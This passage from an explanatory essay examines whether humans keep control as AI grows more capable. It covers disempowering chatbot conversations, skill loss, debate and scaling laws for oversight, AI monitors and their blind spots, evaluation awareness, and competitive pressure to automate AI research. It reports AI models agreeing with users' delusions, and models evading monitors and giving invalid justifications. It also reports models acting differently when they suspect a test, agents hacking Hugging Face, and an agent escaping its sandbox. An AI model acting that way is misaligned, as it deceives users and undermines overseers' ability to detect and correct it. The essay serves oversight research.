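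Severe cases were rare. The most common were conversations that could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, for instance because Claude agreed that the government was plotting against them. These made up 0.076% of the total. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. Some users sent their partner messages written entirely by Claude, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

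Sharma and colleagues then looked at how users rated such conversations. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, and most of those users never expressed regret. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, partly because Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by the users' regret.

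Only some people rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. On 360 invented prompts, it neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers clearly. This evidence shows that users can be pleased with a conversation that has left them less able to run their own lives, but it doesn't prove that companies are training AI to mislead people.

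This is a serious problem for the hope that superintelligence will feel like leverage. The feeling would probably be easy to produce, because people feel in control when things go well, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at making things go well or seem to go well.

Feeling a loss of control is also stronger evidence than feeling in control. Suppose 30% of the people who use some AI at work have lost control of what they produce. One in five of them senses it, and 5% of the others wrongly sense the same thing. About 63% of the people who feel they are losing control are then right. But about 27% of those who feel in control have also lost it, only slightly less than the 30% in the whole group. A company should therefore take complaints about lost control seriously, but not treat a lack of complaints as much evidence that people are still in control.

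Bainbridge observed that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. This confidence still matters, because people who have control but feel helpless probably won't use it.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill often does no harm. Few people can divide 4,182 by 17 in their heads, and hardly any are less free because of it. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about steering by the stars, since a traveller who has forgotten how can use satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values.

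That rule holds as long as the replacement works. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, but brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack navigation satellites. Officers had managed well without the skill, and its absence would have caused no problems until the satellites failed.

A better test is whether anyone can still detect a failure and recover from it before the harm becomes permanent. Mental arithmetic passes this test easily. If a shopper's phone gives 24,960 for 48 × 52, she can tell the answer is wrong because 50 × 50 is 2,500, and she can redo the calculation with another phone or a pencil. But she can make that estimate only because she once practised multiplication, so even an outdated skill may be worth learning if it helps people notice mistakes.

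If d is the chance that someone detects a failure in time and r is the chance that people can then fix it, they correct a share d × r of failures, which can't exceed the smaller of d and r. If d is 90% and r is 10%, they correct 9%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 10%, while doubling r would raise it to 18%.

Not everyone needs to keep the skill to take over from AI. A hospital may need only a few doctors who can work without it, provided they can reach patients in time. But there have to be enough of them to handle the largest failure. If one fault stopped the AI in every hospital in the country, half a dozen experts would be of little use. A second AI might also serve as a backup, if the same fault wouldn't disable both.

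In colonoscopy, recovery is fairly easy at present, because a doctor can switch the system off and look for herself. Detection is harder, because nobody sees the adenoma that a doctor missed, and the cancer may not appear for years. To notice a decline, a hospital would have to keep measuring how many adenomas its doctors find without the system. In programming, Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in the skill people need to detect faults. The imaginary tax office that let AI write its rules fails the test completely, because no minister could still say what the rules were for, so none could tell when they had gone wrong.

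The test is hardest to pass for personal choices, because other people can't check them the way they can check a sum. If a woman can no longer tell whether a message to her husband expresses what she feels, nobody else can tell for her. The same is true, to some extent, of what a whole society wants. Experts could keep its power stations running without AI, but they couldn't decide for everyone what kind of country it should be.

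### Testing people without the AI

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Researchers could test the doctors unaided during the AI period, then again a week and three months after it ends. Results should recover within days or weeks if the Polish doctors had only fallen into a bad habit, but recovery should take longer and require practice if they had lost skill.

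Studying beginners requires a much longer trial. Researchers could have some trainees use AI from their first day and others learn to work unaided first, then test both groups without AI every year for five or ten years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing data can't substitute for such a trial. Workplace records of AI use come mostly from people who already have the skill, and don't show what anyone is learning. Experiments do measure learning, mostly among students and novices, but not how those people would use AI over many years. An employer that already records its workers' AI use could provide some of the missing data by regularly testing their skills.

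Such trials are becoming harder to run because people don't want to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite explicit warnings. METR also had trouble finding programmers willing to take part when they might have to work without it. Researchers who want a comparison group of people who learned their trade without AI should probably recruit one soon.

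To find out whether people notice a loss of skill, researchers could ask them before each unaided test how well they expect to do. Doctors whose expectations fell along with their results would at least know when to call for help, while those whose expectations didn't fall would take over confidently and perform badly.

Researchers could also repeat the moving-dot experiment with a real AI assistant. They would independently vary how often the assistant followed its user's instructions and how well the work turned out, then ask users how much control they had. If the answers depended mainly on how well the work turned out, companies could no longer cite user satisfaction as evidence that people are in control.

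## Whether AI can help people check systems they do not understand

People who have lost a skill, or never had it, may still be able to check the work if AI helps them. The reviewer with 2,400 decisions a day could examine only 120 of them, at four minutes each. If an AI assistant let her do an equally good check in 12 seconds, she could examine them all, and the extra work would not reduce her control. In general, if AI multiplies the work done per human hour by L and the number of good checks per human hour by C, people can keep up as long as C is at least as large as L.

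In twelve seconds, a reviewer can read a note from the AI assistant approving a decision, but how good a check that is depends on her reason for believing the note. Mathematicians have the best solution so far, because they can often verify an AI's work without trusting the AI.

### Proofs that people checked before they understood them

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge wrote on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Fable 5.

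The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the exact statement in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point. If that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map

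(x, y) → (x + y², y)

has determinant 1 everywhere, and (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it.

A single map with a constant, non-zero determinant would refute the conjecture if it sent two different inputs to the same output, because such a map has no inverse. Mathematicians had failed to find one since 1939, but checking a proposed map takes only routine algebra. *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a few lines of code. Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. Several people posted computer-checked verifications on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes one that used the proof checker Isabelle. Others used a different checker, Lean, so a bug in one program would not have been enough to invalidate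 all the verifications.

People knew that the conjecture was false before they knew why this map worked. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain why the map contains the combinations of variables it does, but say that explaining the coefficients of those combinations is an open problem.

The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) shows the difference between checking an AI's work and taking its word. A couple of days after a counterexample to a conjecture was announced, the blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data was older than the discovery. Anyone who relied on that answer would have been wrong about a result that another version of Claude had helped to find, but could have corrected the mistake by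 running the code that checks the counterexample.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026, is harder to check by hand. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean.

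A Lean proof spells out every step in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they were honest. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how mathematicians can also divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence that every piece is correct.

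People still have to read the statement whose proof the kernel has checked. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that every bridge design meeting certain requirements will carry 40 tonnes. If the requirements contradict one another, no design can meet them, so the statement is true but the engineer learns nothing from it about any real bridge. Lean would still accept the proof. Lean's standard mathematical library also defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, which could mislead a reader who didn't know it. But a statement might take 20 lines and its proof 100,000, so a person who reads only the statement can gain a lot of leverage while keeping control of the result.

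That arrangement needs an exact statement of what people want and a checker they can trust, and most decisions have neither. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a school budget fair, and no proof checker can determine whether a new tax will make people move abroad. Much of working life can be partly checked. Programmers can run tests, although code can pass them and still do something its users hate, and forecasters can compare tomorrow's weather with today's forecast. For the many decisions that lack even these checks, researchers have looked for ways to make a fallible judge more reliable.

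### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Scalable oversight means using AI help to supervise AI systems more capable than the supervisors, who may be people or AI systems they trust. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed an early method, debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge would only need to follow the argument rather than find the answer.

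In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debates between language models help people judge answers they can't check themselves. The judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters had the text and could quote from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. This is a large gain, but the judges would have understood the stories if they had been able to read them, whereas someone judging a superintelligence could have the same information it has and still not understand it.

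Kenton and colleagues tested debate on more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information, which come closest to testing a gap in ability, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

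Theorists have also worried that a wrong argument could be so long and complicated that an honest opponent couldn't find the flaw in it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate meant to prevent this. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain assumptions about how stable the answers are. Experiments are needed to test whether real questions satisfy those assumptions.

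AI critics, which look for faults in another system's work, have been tested on more practical tasks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a critic caught more mistakes in code than paid contractors did, but also reported faults that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. More recently, the automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most human testers approved.

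### How oversight scales

The most direct attempt to measure what happens as the gap grows is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a stronger player, Houdini, who tries to get past it, and they rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's score in a game is d points above Houdini's, the Guard should win with probability

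1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A Guard 400 points behind (d = −400) should therefore win about 9% of the time. But a gap in general ability doesn't always produce the same gap in a particular game. The rules may favour the Guard, and extra ability may matter more in some games than in others.

Engels and colleagues fitted this relationship for four games, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 points ahead of the starting Guard in general ability. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding the hidden villain), 10.0% for finding a flaw deliberately planted in code, and 9.4% for a simulated war game. All four rates fell further as the gap grew.

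These estimates already assume some use of a chain, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules give the Guard a 600-point advantage and the total gap is 400 points.

| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
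|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 200 | 91% | 83% |
| 3 | 133 | 94% | 82% |
| 4 | 100 | 95% | 80% |

Two steps are best in this example, and further steps add more risk of failure than they remove. With a total gap of 1,600 points, even the best chain would succeed only about 47% of the time. If the rules gave the Guard no advantage, two steps would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one step.

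The results are discouraging for anyone who would rely on such a chain to control a superintelligence, but they don't show that oversight fails nine times in ten in practice. Houdini was always trying to win, while a company's AI mostly isn't trying to defeat its overseers. Developers can also use several methods together, and can often recover from one failure. Because the players were AI models, the experiments are weak evidence of how well a person would do with the best available help. Still, the Guard's chances fell as the gap grew in all four games, which makes it unlikely that checking will keep up without special effort.

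### Monitoring in late 2026

AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and many are built from the developers' own models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, says that monitoring usually involves one advanced agent reviewing the actions of another, along with the reasoning it wrote down while planning them.

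Such monitors can check far more material than people could by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. At four minutes per transcript, that review would have taken more than 300 people working for a year. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

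That is useful evidence, though a method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. An earlier, smaller search, also by an AI agent, had missed an entire set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so the outside check was valuable even before METR had looked at anything.

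OpenAI wants its first capability threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well developers can track what a model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many features that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. In simulated tests, they also evaded detection more often than earlier models did when the monitor could see only their actions.

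The Chinese news site iFeng, reporting on the same findings, adds that the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may give bad reasons. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that models gave invalid justifications for harmful actions, which could make monitoring harder if a monitor finds them plausible and accepts them.

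Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. The suspicion is correct in a test and is no sign of bad intentions, but it makes good behaviour less informative, because a model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. At that rate, only 40 of every 1,000 runs would show how the model behaves without the suspicion.

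Anthropic's own figure uses a narrower measure. In 43% of test conversations, the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to an actual choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hardly estimates how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because a model that becomes slightly more polite in tests is a much smaller problem than one that stops cheating in them.

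### What an outside reviewer could establish

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. The previous rating was "very low", according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic asked METR to review this part of the *Risk Report*, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the review as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

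Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

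If low capability is the main reason for believing that a model is safe, that reason gets weaker as models improve. The review therefore supports people who want to limit AI's capability more than it supports those who expect monitoring to keep up. The review was fairly light, though, and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

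METR had much better access for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, understandably wanting to keep it from competitors. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic selected, some of which probably came from Claude. The August report also includes a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its own models.

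### Barak's case for AI monitors

Boaz Barak, who also wrote *All Watched Over*, thinks people can stay in charge with this kind of help. He proposes that well-aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. People would then have a stronger AI to help them and would not need to match a dangerous one themselves.

Some arithmetic supports his view. The 2,400 decisions the reviewer oversaw each day contained 24 errors, and she caught about one by checking 120 decisions at random. Suppose an AI monitor flags 90% of the errors and 4% of the correct decisions. It would send her about 117 cases a day, which she has time to examine. If she recognises 80% of the errors among them, she would catch about 17. She would have far more control without working any faster, and would still make the final judgement on every case the monitor sends her.

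Barak also has a political reason to want AI monitors but not an AI ruler. In *All Watched Over* he credits America's survival to checks and balances rather than to the quality of its presidents, and argues that nobody, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. By that reasoning, an AI monitor should have limited powers, like an auditor, and others should watch it.

Mowshowitz praises Barak's case for monitors but thinks it amounts to improving today's methods bit by bit and hoping for the best. The proposal also depends on people knowing which systems are aligned. A mistake about that would be worse than having no monitors, because it would give misaligned systems the lead.

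### Who checks the checker

If people can't tell whether an AI's work is good, they may also be unable to tell whether its monitor is good. They could use a second monitor to check the first, but then they would need a way to check the second.

Human institutions face the same problem. Accountants audit companies, regulators inspect accountants, and courts and newspapers expose regulators, but there is no one at the top whom everybody trusts. This works fairly well because the people involved have different employers and motives, so anyone committing fraud has to fool or corrupt many of them. If ten independent auditors each miss a fraud 20% of the time, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If ten copies of one AI model each miss a fraud 20% of the time, and always in the same cases, all ten will miss it 20% of the time, just as one copy would.

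The reviewer's monitor has this weakness if it comes from the same model as the system it watches. Suppose half of the 24 errors are of a kind that the model tends to miss, and the monitor flags only 10% of those. The reviewer would then catch about 10 errors a day instead of 17. She would have trouble noticing, because the number of cases the monitor sends her would fall only from about 117 a day to 107, and most would still be false alarms.

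People can stop the regress at something simple enough to trust without further checking, such as a proof checker's kernel in mathematics or the number of crashes for a self-driving car. Planted errors can serve this purpose for a monitor, since the people who planted them know the answers, although a monitor that finds planted errors may miss unfamiliar ones. Having separate companies build the worker and the monitor would reduce shared faults but probably not remove them, because companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods. The regress is therefore manageable unless people have nothing simple to check against, in which case it is a serious problem.

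Even with a perfectly reliable monitor, people would know only that it had found nothing wrong. They would not know what the system was doing or what it might have done instead. As with the chess program, someone can have control without knowing this if she can choose the result and see whether she got it. But a lift passenger who knew only that she was going somewhere an inspector considered suitable would be safe without having any control over where she went.

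### Checking the work and choosing the goal

A monitor can compare a system's work with a goal, but this keeps people in control only if they chose the goal. In the case of the Jacobian conjecture, people did choose it. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Claude then found something no person had found, and people could tell that it answered their question.

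Most public choices involve both kinds of question. Suppose a town is considering a bypass, and an AI predicts that the bypass would take 30% of the traffic off the high street. Other systems can test the calculation, and anyone can count cars after the road opens. But testing can't settle whether quieter streets are worth the business that the shops would lose. The residents have to decide that, and they may decide badly.

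AI could also help the residents decide about the bypass. It could point out that the quieter street would be near the primary school, or find a town that built a similar road and regretted it. A debate between two AI systems would at least give the residents both sides. But researchers judge debate by whether people reach an answer already known to be correct, and the bypass decision has no such answer. If half the residents change their minds after listening to the AI, they may have learned something important, or the AI may just have been very persuasive. Success in the experiments so far is therefore weak evidence that AI can help people choose goals without choosing for them.

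Checks also tend to include goals, because somebody has to tell a monitor what counts as an error. If that takes too long, people will ask AI to write the criteria. A monitor might then flag a delayed ambulance but not a lonely old man, without anyone having decided that loneliness doesn't matter. Criteria are shorter than thousands of decisions and easier for people to examine, so reviewing them is one of the better uses of scarce human time.

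### Measuring whether checking keeps up

Researchers could measure L and C directly. They would give people problems whose answers the researchers know but the participants can't work out, in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. One AI would do the work, the researchers would plant faults in some of it, and a second AI would help the participants check it. The researchers would repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, keeping the participants' skill and the time per check about the same. If participants kept catching the same share of faults while the AI did more work per hour, checking would be keeping up. A steady fall in that share would suggest that Engels and colleagues' curves apply to people as well.

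The helper should come from the same family of models as the worker in half of the trials, and from a different company in the other half. Comparing the two would show how much of the help is lost to shared blind spots. It would also be worth asking participants what would happen if one fact in the case changed. Someone who understands the work can usually answer this, unlike someone who has only learned that it passed.

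Testing whether people choose their own goals requires a different method. People could make a real decision with an AI's help, such as whether their town should build a bypass, and then read the best opposing case from another AI with no stake in their first answer. Researchers could ask them again a year or two later, once they had lived with the result. If most people stood by their choices for reasons they could explain, the AI had probably helped them decide. If their answers depended mainly on which system they had used last, it would be hard to say that the decisions were theirs, even if other systems had carefully checked the traffic figures.

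## Whether competition and dependence make delegation hard to reverse

Even an excellent monitor is useful only to a firm that is willing to pay for it and wait for its results. Managers who could do the work themselves, and would recognise errors in it, may still cut human review because a rival has. A few years later, they may be unable to afford to bring it back. The view that leverage strengthens control assumes that people can take back what they delegate, so whether it holds depends largely on what taking it back would cost.

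### Two firms that would both rather keep review

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and AI does most of the work at both. Each decides whether to keep people reviewing the AI's output. Their customers are worth $200 million a year, which the firms split equally if they make the same choice. If only one cuts review, it delivers faster and takes $130 million, leaving $70 million for the other. Review costs a firm $20 million a year. A firm that cuts review has accidents that cost it $15 million a year and cost its rival another $15 million, because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

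The yearly profits, in millions, are as follows, with the first firm's profit given first.

| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps review | 80, 80 | 35, 115 |
| First firm cuts review | 115, 35 | 70, 70 |

Each firm earns 35 more by cutting review, whatever the other does. So both cut it and earn 70 each, although each would have earned 80 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The cut is also hard to reverse, because if one firm brings back its reviewers alone, its earnings fall from 70 to 35.

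Liability can change the result. Suppose a firm without review also has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $6 billion of harm to outsiders, or $60 million a year on average. If courts made the firm pay in full, cutting review would gain it $35 million a year and cost it $60 million, so both firms would keep review. But a firm worth $1 billion would go bankrupt before paying $6 billion. Its average bill would be only $10 million a year, and cutting review would still be profitable. Lawmakers could require insurance to cover the rest, if insurers would sell it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework for AI, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that gives a developer's other duties force, but in this example liability is weakest against the largest accidents.

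A shared rule works if breaking it costs a firm more than the $35 million it gains. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $140 million. Customers could also solve the problem by paying a firm an extra $40 million a year for work that people have reviewed. A hospital or a bank might well pay this, but it would need some way to tell whether reviewers were really checking the work or just approving 97% of what they saw.

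The firms might also keep review without outside help, because they compete year after year. A firm that cuts review first gains 35 in the first year. If its rival then cuts too, both earn 10 a year less than they did with review, and the first firm loses its whole gain over the next three and a half years. If the rival takes two years to notice, the first firm gains 70, which takes seven years to lose. Restraint therefore depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing and caring about the distant future. A company that expects AI to transform its industry within two years has little reason to care about losses in the fifth year.

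### Automating AI research

The companies developing the most advanced AI are close to this situation. There are only a few of them, they are rarely more than months apart, and they are using AI to automate their own research. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of building better AI. People would eventually be left reading results, reviewing AI-written reports and trying to check that the systems were still on task. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

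The companies wouldn't go as far as Piper's title. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But a person's oversight is mostly formal if each new report arrives before they have finished the last one. Piper thinks there isn't enough human attention to monitor as many AI researchers as the companies hope to run.

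Competition tempts laboratories to delegate research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Still, a laboratory that insisted on human researchers for this kind of work would fall behind quickly.

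In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its AI research and development it delegates to Claude, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August, Claude led about 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The figures are rough, partly because Claude studied how each kind of task was done and another copy graded the result.

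Delegating a quarter of the work does not necessarily mean giving up control of it, but the figures on supervision are less reassuring. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them reach a person. If each took an hour to read properly, reading them all would take 2,500 full-time reviewers. Fifty may be enough if most of the flags are trivial, but software makes that judgement. Its role in choosing which of the agents' actions people review is the clearest sign in the published figures that people are giving up control.

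People at Google DeepMind seem to have kept more control. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A contribution could mean designing the change or correcting one line, so 88% is an upper limit on the share of changes that people really decided. It is also hard to compare with Anthropic's 26%, which covers research as well as code.

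DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. METR found that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. If human steering explains even part of that difference, DeepMind is giving up speed to keep control, as the two-firm game predicts. But the companies differ in many other ways, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains.

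Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, calls the wider process "AI handoff". *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines this as people handing over significant decision-making power to AI systems, which would cover both deliberate handover and gradual ceding. Apollo published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* in November. Mowshowitz summarises it as warning about the risks and calling for governments to quickly get a much better view of the situation through reports on how much of their work companies have automated. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

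Disclosure wouldn't make companies keep human review, but it would shorten the time they could cut it unnoticed. Reporting only the share of code written by AI wouldn't show who controls the research, since a laboratory could let AI write all its code while people still chose what to build and when to stop, and another could write half its code by hand but let AI decide how to train the next model. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose many authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, sensibly recommends that companies report whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

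### Slowing down alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. In terms of the game, the signatories would prefer 80 and expect 70. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but it doesn't show them keeping control, since it commits no company to slowing down.

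A month later OpenAI slowed down anyway. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

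OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while under competitive pressure. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business site Yicai that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Anthropic had said only days earlier that it saw no need to slow down, but by 2 September it too had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

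In the simplest version of the game, neither company would have paused. One explanation for the pauses is that a serious incident makes a company expect worse consequences from its own accidents. The pauses were also short. By 8 September, OpenAI was promoting Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). Altman had said the slowdown would affect later releases. Some commenters quoted by Yicai suspected that laboratories could use safety to explain away a disappointing training run, and outsiders would have trouble telling such an excuse from a real safety concern.

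Even so, the August pause is the best evidence here that people kept control. They noticed a problem, stopped valuable work and changed how they supervised it. They had to stop again in September, after an agent escaped from its sandbox, so the first changes apparently weren't enough.

One of the August changes deals with competitive pressure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that staff must pause a run if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, so the work stops if a reviewer is busy or undecided. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised also involves human review, but developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline, so a shortage of reviewers would benefit the developer.

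### How dependence builds up

Competition makes it costly for one firm to take work back alone. Dependence can prevent it even when every firm agrees.

Growth alone can make a firm dependent on AI. Suppose an insurer has 40 assessors who each settle 10 claims a day. With AI, it keeps them all and settles 2,000 claims a day instead of 400. To settle that many without AI, it would need 200 assessors, so it is 160 short, though its 40 may be as skilled as ever. It has probably also promised customers an answer within the hour and set its prices accordingly, which would make it harder to go back.

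Usually some of the assessors leave too, and take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down. Anthropic employees describe an early form of this in *When AI builds itself*. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Through those favours, people also learned which colleagues understood each part of the system, and a company would need to know that if its AI stopped working.

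Records can also make it hard for a firm to stop using its AI. A human assessor's file might contain two pages of reasons, but an agent may leave a transcript of several hundred pages, and there may be thousands of those a day. Anthropic already needed Claude to search its own transcripts for security incidents, because there were far too many for people to read. Going back to human assessors is harder still if the insurer has trained a model on its past claims and then stopped keeping a manual, because the experience is then in the model's weights and no one can copy it out as rules for new staff.

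A firm may also depend on a single supplier, which can raise its prices, change the model or go out of business. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier ready, though it would still depend on AI. If a model is downloadable, the firm can also keep a copy that the developer can't withdraw.

Chinese open-weight AI models can be hard to give up, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes the report. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They warned that removing them later would take years.

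The chairs have an interest in that conclusion. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and promote American ones, and the case for acting now is stronger if waiting makes removal harder. A programmer can often switch a coding tool to another model in a minute, but the warning is plausible for a company that has customised a model and built hundreds of products on it. In 2020 Congress set up a programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks, and in December 2024 it voted another $3 billion for the unfinished work. The comparison is loose, because replacing software doesn't require taking equipment down from masts.

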